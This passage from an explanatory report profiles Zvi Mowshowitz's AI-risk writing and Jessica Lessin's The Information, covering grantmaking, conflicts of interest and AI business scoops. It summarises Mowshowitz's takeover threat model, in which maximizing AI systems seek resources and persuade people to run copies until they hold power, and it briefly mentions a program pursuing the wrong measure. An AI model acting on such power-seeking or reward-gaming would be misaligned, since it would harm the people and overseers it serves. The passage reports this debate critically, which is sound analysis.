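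The size of his audience is uncertain. Yespress gives an undated figure of more than 33,000 subscribers, which would be about three times Transformer's own published count for April 2026.

### Fifty per cent

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution that he says 50% when he has to guess. He sees little or no value in a future that people survive but no longer control.

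Mowshowitz begins by predicting that people will ask AI to make the most money, please the most people or find them the most dates. A system trying to maximize anything does better with more resources and influence, so it will tend to seek both. Competition strengthens this tendency, because systems spread by gathering resources or persuading people to run more copies of them. If these systems are also better than people at achieving their goals, they end up with the power.

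Alignment, or making a system do what its makers intend, solves only part of the problem. People would still have to agree on what to ask for, and many obedient systems competing for different owners could still lead to a bad result for everyone. Mowshowitz guessed that in about half of the cases where humanity loses, alignment would have failed, and in the other half it would have succeeded but disaster would have followed anyway. With a p(doom) of 50%, each outcome has a probability of roughly 25%. He thought foom less likely than a slower rise, but warned that safety methods may stop working just when a system becomes dangerous and there might be no second try.

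The step about instructions is the easiest to doubt. Someone who asks for the most money rarely means by any means necessary, and a system that understands language well can recognise that. The point about competition still holds, because it requires only many systems and some process that favours those that seek power. Clark's burning boat is a small example of a program pursuing the wrong measure, though it had no way to gather power.

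Mowshowitz puts little weight on the number itself. If it were in single digits, he said, it might make sense to take some chances for AI's benefits, and if it were in the nineties, people would have to consider very different actions. In between, he sees almost no action that makes sense at 10% but not at 90%. This makes his position hard to shift and raises the question of whether any ordinary news could change it. His answer was that his estimate should move all the time as he learns, and that he was almost certainly thinking badly about some of the steps.

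Yespress gives Mowshowitz's p(doom) as 60–70%, though a figure in his own words would be more trustworthy. His reasoning had not softened by December 2026. In issue 197 he opposes "handoverism", the view that people should hand the future to AI. He argues that once a superintelligence exists, even an aligned one, strong forces will push people into a handover, and the known alternatives all look worse. This is the second half of his 2023 argument, which he now covers in a separate post.

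He has always been much calmer about the AI that people already use. In 2023 he called the language models then available almost entirely positive and thought most fears of misuse were overblown. In November 2026 he tentatively accepted Anthropic's judgement that the risk from misalignment in its newest model was low.

### Stopping, pacing and state law

*Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), from 2 November, opens with the line "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that." SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander, a prominent blogger who also worries about AI, supports a global pause but objects to campaigners who mainly or only demand that labs and their staff stop on their own. Mowshowitz replies that stopping is the obvious thing to do and that anyone who carries on needs a very good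 reason. In one heading, he calls building something that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", meaning wrong regardless of the consequences. He also concedes that he and Alexander differ less in practice than it may seem.

Mowshowitz claims that people who quit a lab and raise the alarm have an effect. His guide for donors cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and gave up what looked like most of his net worth to keep the right to criticize it. According to Mowshowitz, this led OpenAI to let other former staff speak, and the vice president of the United States read Kokotajlo's later forecast, *AI 2027*. The resignation drew attention but didn't stop OpenAI from building stronger models, and Alexander disagrees about whether attention is enough.

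By the end of 2026 the labs were discussing a slower pace of AI development. Dario Amodei had written two essays on "pacing the frontier", the second of which listed five things AI legislation should include. To help track progress, OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time, which measures how well they predict text. Mowshowitz covers both, but he asks for more than a slower pace. He thinks it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build a superintelligence without a good plan for what happens if it works. Slowing down would give people time to find a plan, and he sees no sign that anyone has one.

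Mowshowitz's view of ordinary regulation is clearest in the dispute over Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026. He found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. But it would have overridden so much state law that he did not consider it clearly better than passing nothing. Cimino explained that congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's proposals would look like as a bill, and that the ideas on pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz was unconvinced. He argued that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it asks for, so Anthropic would presumably settle for even less. That inference is a little harsh if the offices did request the text, but a draft in Congress can become the starting point for a negotiation even if its author didn't intend it to.

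### A "frustrating company"

A week later, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covered the wider question of what kind of company had written the bill. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, had listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year. They included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up its own research, the end of its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough, and the draft bill. Amodei replied by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as backing SB 53, delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. He called Calvin's first four items ordinary business, defended the changes to the safety policy as necessary flexibility, and admitted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better.

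Mowshowitz printed the whole reply, told readers they were free to skip it, and praised Amodei for answering at length. He accepts that the sacrifices were real, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them. He considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate, and writes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and also "insufficient to meet the moment".

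His verdict on Anthropic depends on how hard the problem is. If careful work by people who care can make AI safe, he thinks Anthropic is well placed to do it. If the problem is much harder than that, the outlook is grim for everyone. In 2023 he said it hardly matters whether doom is 10% or 90% likely. But it seems to matter a lot for judging Anthropic, because a reader who puts the risk near 10% could reasonably support the company.

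The same mixture appears in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his review of a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, defines the company's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, and one at CB-2 could replace the rare experts whose skill limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, and Mowshowitz agrees.

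The test behind that rating gave teams 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing their reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but none of the reports has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz calls such ratings a matter of "vibes" because the numbers rise a little and Anthropic decides whether they have crossed a line. He wants to know what number would have crossed it. He expects somebody to find a way around the models' weaknesses one day, and he doubts that this method will give advance warning.

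The objection is strong, and the system card strengthens it. The teams had trouble with the software around the model, and the model did not necessarily cause that trouble. A better interface might therefore raise the scores without a new model, and so without a new system card.

Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's autonomy rating for Mythos 5.2 outright, under a heading that accuses the company of gaslighting its readers. Anthropic had decided that the model did not reach its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three.

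### Steering other people's money

In 2023 Mowshowitz said the person he most wanted to reach was Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ahead of President Biden. He also hoped that anyone working at a lab would pass his ideas on to their superiors. He was wary of frightening the general public, who might demand rules that spoil useful products without restricting dangerous ones. There is little evidence of how well he has reached the people he wanted to. Amodei's long reply in October was to Calvin, so it doesn't show that Amodei reads the blog.

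His influence on grants is much better documented. Jaan Tallinn, who has also given to Tarbell, created the Survival and Flourishing Fund largely to have others decide on his donations, so that people would stop treating every conversation with him as a chance to raise money. Mowshowitz helped to choose its grants in the 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds. Each participant estimates how much the next dollar would be worth at each organization, and they take turns giving to the one where they think it would be worth most.

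*Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the strain of being a recommender. The fund expects each recommender to work about 30 hours, and Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times that. The latest round still had over 200 applications after a first cut, more than anyone could keep in mind. He doesn't give a total for the grants he chose, but says the sums could rival his lifetime earnings.

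He turned his notes from the 2024 and 2025 rounds into *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the guide in which he also reviewed Tarbell. It sorts groups by his confidence in them and by how much money they could use. He leaves out any organization he considers a poor choice without saying so, and removes any that asks, so a reader can't tell a group he rejected from one he never examined. In July 2026 Mowshowitz still planned a third edition for that year, but in *Giving Tuesday* he wrote that he hadn't had time.

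He writes about groups he helps to fund. The guide recommends Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. He had judged its application the most compelling of the 2024 round among those where he had no conflict of interest, and the fund later gave it a grant. His top choice is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. He discloses that he sits on the board of an organization with ties to Lightcone, publishes on its site and has known its staff for years. The guide lists Balsa and his own blog first, under the heading "Organizations that Are Literally Me".

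In July 2026 Mowshowitz became an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform from Oliver Habryka, one of Lightcone's leaders. According to Habryka's launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, over $100 million in grants had been made with his team's earlier software. The new platform was expected to give away about $20 million in its first round. Donors keep control of their money, and as an evaluator Mowshowitz receives 2% of whatever they give on his advice. He announced the fee in July, but when he recommended the platform to busy donors in issue 197, he mentioned his role beside the link and not the fee.

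Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic might soon have a lot of money to give away. This came true for Anthropic within about a year, when the company listed its shares, though the forecast was a fairly safe one. He now has an awkward financial interest, since he earns a fee when newly rich lab employees follow his advice. He worries that the role could distort what people tell him, but says this has not happened in his work for Tallinn's fund. He published his harshest posts about Anthropic in October and November, after he had taken the job and while the company's staff were waiting to sell their shares.

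## Jessica Lessin's The Information: scoops on AI companies for paying readers

Mowshowitz publishes every post for free and lives on donations. Jessica Lessin built The Information on the idea that people in business would pay a high price for technology news they could not find elsewhere. She owns the company, is its chief executive and still writes for it.

### From The Wall Street Journal to a $399 subscription

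Lessin spent eight years at The Wall Street Journal, covering Facebook, Google and Apple. In Digiday's *How Jessica Lessin used her reporting chops to build The Information*, a profile from about three years after the launch, she recalls interviewing too many media companies that were rushing to give their work to Google and Facebook without thinking about the long term. A site that sells advertising needs page views, so it has a reason to repeat what other outlets are reporting. Lessin wanted to publish only exclusives, and thought a small number of readers who used them at work could pay for the reporting.

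Jessica Lessin launched The Information in late 2013 with family money and no advertising. Subscribers got two stories a day for $399 a year, about the price of The Wall Street Journal. Digiday reported in early 2015 that the company had subscribers "in the low thousands" and nine employees, five of them in the newsroom. The media analyst Thomas Baekdal thought growth would be very difficult, because the company was asking people to pay a lot before they knew whether the articles were worth it.

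By the time of the profile, Lessin claimed that The Information had grown to more than 10,000 subscribers and had a positive cash flow. It had also added a $10,000 tier for investors. In 2018 subscriptions brought in over 90% of revenue, and the company had 23 reporters and no salespeople, according to Digiday's *The Information's Jessica Lessin on five years of subscription journalism*. In October 2026 The Information still charged $399, so it had become cheaper after inflation. It also sold a Pro version, with databases and company org charts, for $749.

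The Information's October 2026 job advert *Reporter, Big Money and Tech* refers to "700,000 active readers", but many of them probably don't pay. In 2018 Lessin said the publication had ten times as many readers as subscribers, because people could read stories in exchange for an email address. The same ratio would give about 70,000 subscribers today, but this is only a rough guess because the ratio is so old.

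Roush (2026), in *The Information’s Lessin explains its growth*, reports that the outlet's revenue and profit rose 30% in the first half of 2026, driven by advertising and sponsorship. Lessin said subscriptions were holding up but were "definitely the harder part of the business".

### Sponsors, an investor and a friend

The technology companies and banks that The Information covers are also obvious customers for its advertising. A sponsor that dislikes a story can withdraw far more money than a reader who cancels a $399 subscription, so a tough story could cost the company more as its sponsorship revenue grows.

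On The Information's About page, Lessin states that she owns the publication, that it has no venture capital or corporate owners, and that it sometimes does business with companies it covers, such as event sponsorships. She adds, "Those never affect coverage." The Information used the same words in 2021, before the recent growth in advertising. They are an assurance more than a rule, and the page has no rules on which shares staff may own or when a reporter must step aside. The company had a more practical safeguard at its early conferences, where sponsors such as Goldman Sachs, Comcast and Alibaba could not appear on stage.

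Lessin's husband, Sam Lessin, is a general partner at Slow Ventures, a venture capital firm. His member profile, The Information's *Sam Lessin*, lists that job and, presumably as a joke, an internship at The Information. The tie is public, but the About page omits it, even though a venture investor can gain or lose from stories about startups.

Lessin's husband is a former Facebook executive, and the couple are friends of Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, competes with the other large AI developers. In 2016 Lessin defended Facebook in an opinion article for the New York Times. The only disclosure printed with it was that her husband had worked there "for a brief period". Liz Spayd, the paper's public editor, wrote that this "doesn't cut it" because he had reported directly to Zuckerberg (quoted in Currier, 2016). A spokesperson for The Information replied that Lessin had submitted a longer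 disclosure than the one the Times printed.

In July 2025 Lessin interviewed her friend Mark Zuckerberg to launch TITV, her company's video show, and it was up to her to disclose the friendship. The sound failed, and the company published a transcript and video the next day. Darcy (2025), in *The Information Gap*, described discontent among media insiders about the friendship. Roush (2025), in *The Information’s Lessin criticized for not disclosing Zuckerberg friendship*, relayed a New York Post report that Lessin had not mentioned it in the interview or on the website.

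Lessin had answered such criticism years earlier by pointing out that her site is often critical of Facebook and arguing that its tough stories prove its independence. Those stories count in her favour, but readers can't tell from them which questions she chose not to ask, and she could easily have added a sentence of disclosure. The page that sells subscriptions also invites readers to hear what Zuckerberg says about The Information.

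### The AI, China and finance desks

Stephanie Palazzolo's *AI Agenda*, The Information's main AI newsletter, first appeared on 24 July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. She now writes it four times a week. Several of the company's other current newsletters also cover AI. Anissa Gardizy and Ann Davis Vaughan cover large technology companies' spending on energy and industrial plant in *AI Infrastructure*. *Applied AI* is about businesses that automate work, and Ken Brown's weekly finance newsletter focuses on who is funding AI.

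Amir Efrati, who helped launch the company after nine years at the Journal, is co-executive editor and still reports on AI. On 15 October 2026 Lessin promoted Nick Wingfield, a former New York Times reporter, to share the job with Efrati, according to *The Information Promotes Nick Wingfield to Co-Executive Editor* (Katz, 2026). Wingfield replaced Martin Peers, Lessin's former editor at the Journal, who became editor-at-large and will work on expanding the newsletters. Meredith Mazzilli became finance editor in the same reshuffle.

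Sri Muppidi joined The Information to cover venture capital and startups, according to a staff memo by Efrati that Talking Biz News reported on. By December 2025 she was the OpenAI reporter, according to The Information's *Axios CEO on ‘Post-News’ Era, Tubi CEO on TikTok Awards* (2025), an episode of TITV. Aaron Holmes and Cory Weinberg recently wrote an exclusive on hackers who used Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to automate attacks on banks.

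Lessin traces her interest in China to a trip she made about ten years ago. Jing Yang runs the Asia bureau from Hong Kong, where Juro Osawa, another former Journal reporter, also works. Yang, Osawa and Qianer Liu have written most of the outlet's exclusives on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI lab.

### The slowdown at OpenAI

In November 2024 Palazzolo, Efrati and Erin Woo reported that OpenAI's models were improving more slowly. Labs had improved each generation mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. The labs expected larger models and more data to keep bringing steady gains.

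According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, anonymous staff told reporters that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. The finished model was better than GPT-4, but the improvement was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One OpenAI employee told The Information that Orion might not beat earlier models at coding. The reporters' sources also said that developers had used up most of the publicly available text. The Information added that OpenAI was working on new techniques to make up for the slowdown, and that Google had faced similar problems.

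OpenAI employees publicly disputed the wider conclusion. The Marketing AI Institute quotes one of them, who posted on X as Adam.GPT, as saying there were now two ways to improve a model. Developers could train it for longer, which he insisted still worked, or let it use more computing power on each answer, as OpenAI's o1 model did.

The report has held up well as an account of Orion. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, a modest name for a system that staff had expected to be a big advance. A forecast of a slowdown across AI would have been badly wrong. The benchmark scores behind Clark's 60% forecast kept climbing steeply into 2026. Labs got much of that progress by training models to reason and to work as agents. This was consistent with the original story, which had reported the search for new techniques.

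Some who repeated the story were less careful. Reuters soon published a similar report, in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start a rival, said that the results of pretraining had levelled off. On 26 November, *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (Sparks, 2024), a policy commentary from Georgetown University's law school, said that Orion was "not reliably performing better than GPT-4 itself" and that the era of exponential growth might be ending. The Information's sources had described a smaller improvement than expected, but the commentary cast doubt on whether there was any improvement, so people who read only this free version got a less accurate account than The Information's subscribers.

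### DeepSeek's money

Lessin said in September 2026 that her reporters "were the first to report about DeepSeek". That is hard to accept without a date. *High Flyer*, an encyclopedia article on the Chinese hedge fund that is DeepSeek's parent, cites a Financial Times profile of the fund from 9 June 2024. The Information would need an earlier story for Lessin's claim to hold even among large English-language outlets.

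The Information's later work on DeepSeek reflects better on it. In January 2025, when cheap and capable DeepSeek models set off a panic, people on X declared that American AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia were finished. In *Is DeepSeek an Extinction Event?*, Palazzolo told subscribers that the truth was "a lot more nuanced".

On 19 February 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was considering outside money for the first time. Nothing more definite followed until 17 April 2026, when The Information reported that the lab was in talks to raise money at a valuation above $10 billion. Five days later it put the figure above $20 billion, and four people with knowledge of the conversations named Tencent and Alibaba as possible investors. The first story described a dilemma that DeepSeek had not yet resolved, so the fourteen-month gap doesn't make it wrong. But the gap does show that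 investors can learn little about timing from a report that a company is "weighing" something.

The revenue figures need more care. In July 2026 The Information reported that DeepSeek's annualized revenue, which is income from a short recent period scaled up to a full year, was close to $500 million. In August it reported, citing two people with knowledge of the lab's finances, that DeepSeek had brought in $70.7 million over the first seven months of the year. At $500 million a year, or about $42 million a month, DeepSeek would bring in more than that in two months. Both numbers can be right only if revenue jumped sharply around the start of July, or if the July figure counted something different. A reader who saw only the first headline would probably have thought DeepSeek's business was much bigger than it was.

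### A deposition and a forecast

Some important stories at The Information don't depend on anonymous sources. In late 2025, its reporter Rocket Drew wrote about Sutskever's newly public deposition. Drew reported that Sutskever told attorneys Anthropic initially expressed "excitement" about a possible merger after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. The deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI.

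Drew's story is the most reliable of these reports because anyone could check it against the transcript. But the transcript proves only what Sutskever said. He was speaking two years after the event about how another company had reacted, and people at Anthropic may remember it differently.

Early in 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic had raised its revenue forecast for the year by 20% but delayed the date when it expected to bring in more cash than it spent. Such a report is accurate if the company really made the forecast, even if sales turn out differently. The leak was most valuable while Anthropic was private and published no accounts. The company's filing for its share offering in October gave everyone audited results, so subscribers now have less of an advantage.

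### Risk as company news

Lessin's statement on the About page doesn't mention AI risk, and The Information has no declared position on it comparable to Transformer's. Its coverage usually treats safety as an issue affecting companies. When Amodei testified at a Senate hearing on AI in July 2023, The Information's *AI Agenda* ran the headline "Capitol Hill Stumps Anthropic on its Google Relationship". That October, *AI Agenda* described President Biden's coming executive order on AI as "industry-friendly". In March 2024, when OpenAI appointed new directors after the fight over Altman, The Information called the old board a "quirky group of academics and techies". An article the same week covered how big technology companies were tackling deepfakes.

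This approach can uncover things that matter for safety. The senators' question about Anthropic was good because a lab that depends on Google for money may find it harder to slow down. But a reader who wants to know whether an executive order would prevent a disaster learns mainly how the industry feels about it. The Information comes closest to treating danger as a subject in itself when someone has already misused a product, as in the story about attacks on banks. It has hosted Tarbell fellows but is still not a publication about AI safety.

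### "The integrity to say no"

Lessin's own writing on AI is also mostly about business. She spotted the subject early. In a New York Times profile, Lee (2020) gives her view that reporters were counting how many cars companies sold while missing the AI and driver networks that could make that number obsolete.

Lessin made her fullest argument against publishers' deals with AI companies in *Media Companies Are Making a Huge Mistake With AI* (2024), an essay for The Atlantic. OpenAI was offering publishers money to train its models on their journalism, typically $1 million to $5 million a year, and News Corp had agreed to a five-year deal worth up to $250 million. Lessin called such deals "settling without litigation", since AI companies had already taken the work without permission. She reminded publishers that they had trusted Apple's iPad, Google's search and Facebook's video, and had lost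 out each time. She thought AI deals were even worse, because a chatbot that answers a reader's question removes the reason to open the article. She also argued that no one could set a fair price. Some publishers wanted a share of revenue based on how much of the training data was theirs, but they would have no way to check the calculation. She urged them to wait, protect their archives and "have the integrity to say no".

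Days later The Atlantic licensed its archive to OpenAI, as Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) reported on 29 May.

The essay relies partly on the mistakes of early chatbots, such as advice from Google's AI to glue cheese to a pizza, and that part is now dated. Lessin's point about lost readers has grown stronger as the systems have improved. Digiday has since reported that the Daily Mail's click-throughs fall by 80–90% when Google shows an AI summary, although the paper's direct traffic has kept the overall damage small. Lessin can also be patient more easily than most publishers, because she owns a profitable company whose readers come for exclusives. A newspaper that is about to lay people off may need the money now.

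Since then, her published remarks have focused on products and markets. In posts on her site's forum, she said she was excited to try OpenAI's o1, asked whether chip startups were a bubble, and, after interviewing Amazon's chief executive at Davos, highlighted his comments on data centres and AI chips.

### Who the reporting is for

The Information's job advert describes its readers as founders, chief executives, investors, bankers and other executives who want to know what the smartest investors are doing "before the rest of the market catches up". This suggests that the company sells a head start, which loses its value once everyone has it. The readers are also sources. Lessin set up a Slack channel where subscribers can talk to reporters, and Digiday found that it produced plenty of tips. Reporters who rely on insiders for both money and information may find it harder to notice what insiders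 don't care about.

Lessin has been open about whom she serves, saying in 2018 that she had set out to be valuable to Silicon Valley and its decision-makers. She defends this by arguing that subscriptions make her answer to readers instead of chasing traffic, and that good reporting spreads even when it is sold by subscription. On the About page, she claims that outlets such as the Journal, the Times and Bloomberg have followed her stories thousands of times. She also argues that her coverage of secret terms in venture deals, and what they mean for employees, has changed how some investors behave.

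The defence is fair for stories about misconduct or money, which other reporters can confirm and publish free of charge. It is weaker for policy, which needs steady attention and which few investors will pay to read about. Cartwright and Somaiya of the media newsletter Breaker reported that in 2025 the company dismissed two features reporters, one of whom had started covering technology policy and the Trump administration only months before. One of the dismissed reporters called it a layoff, but Lessin publicly denied that there had been any layoffs.
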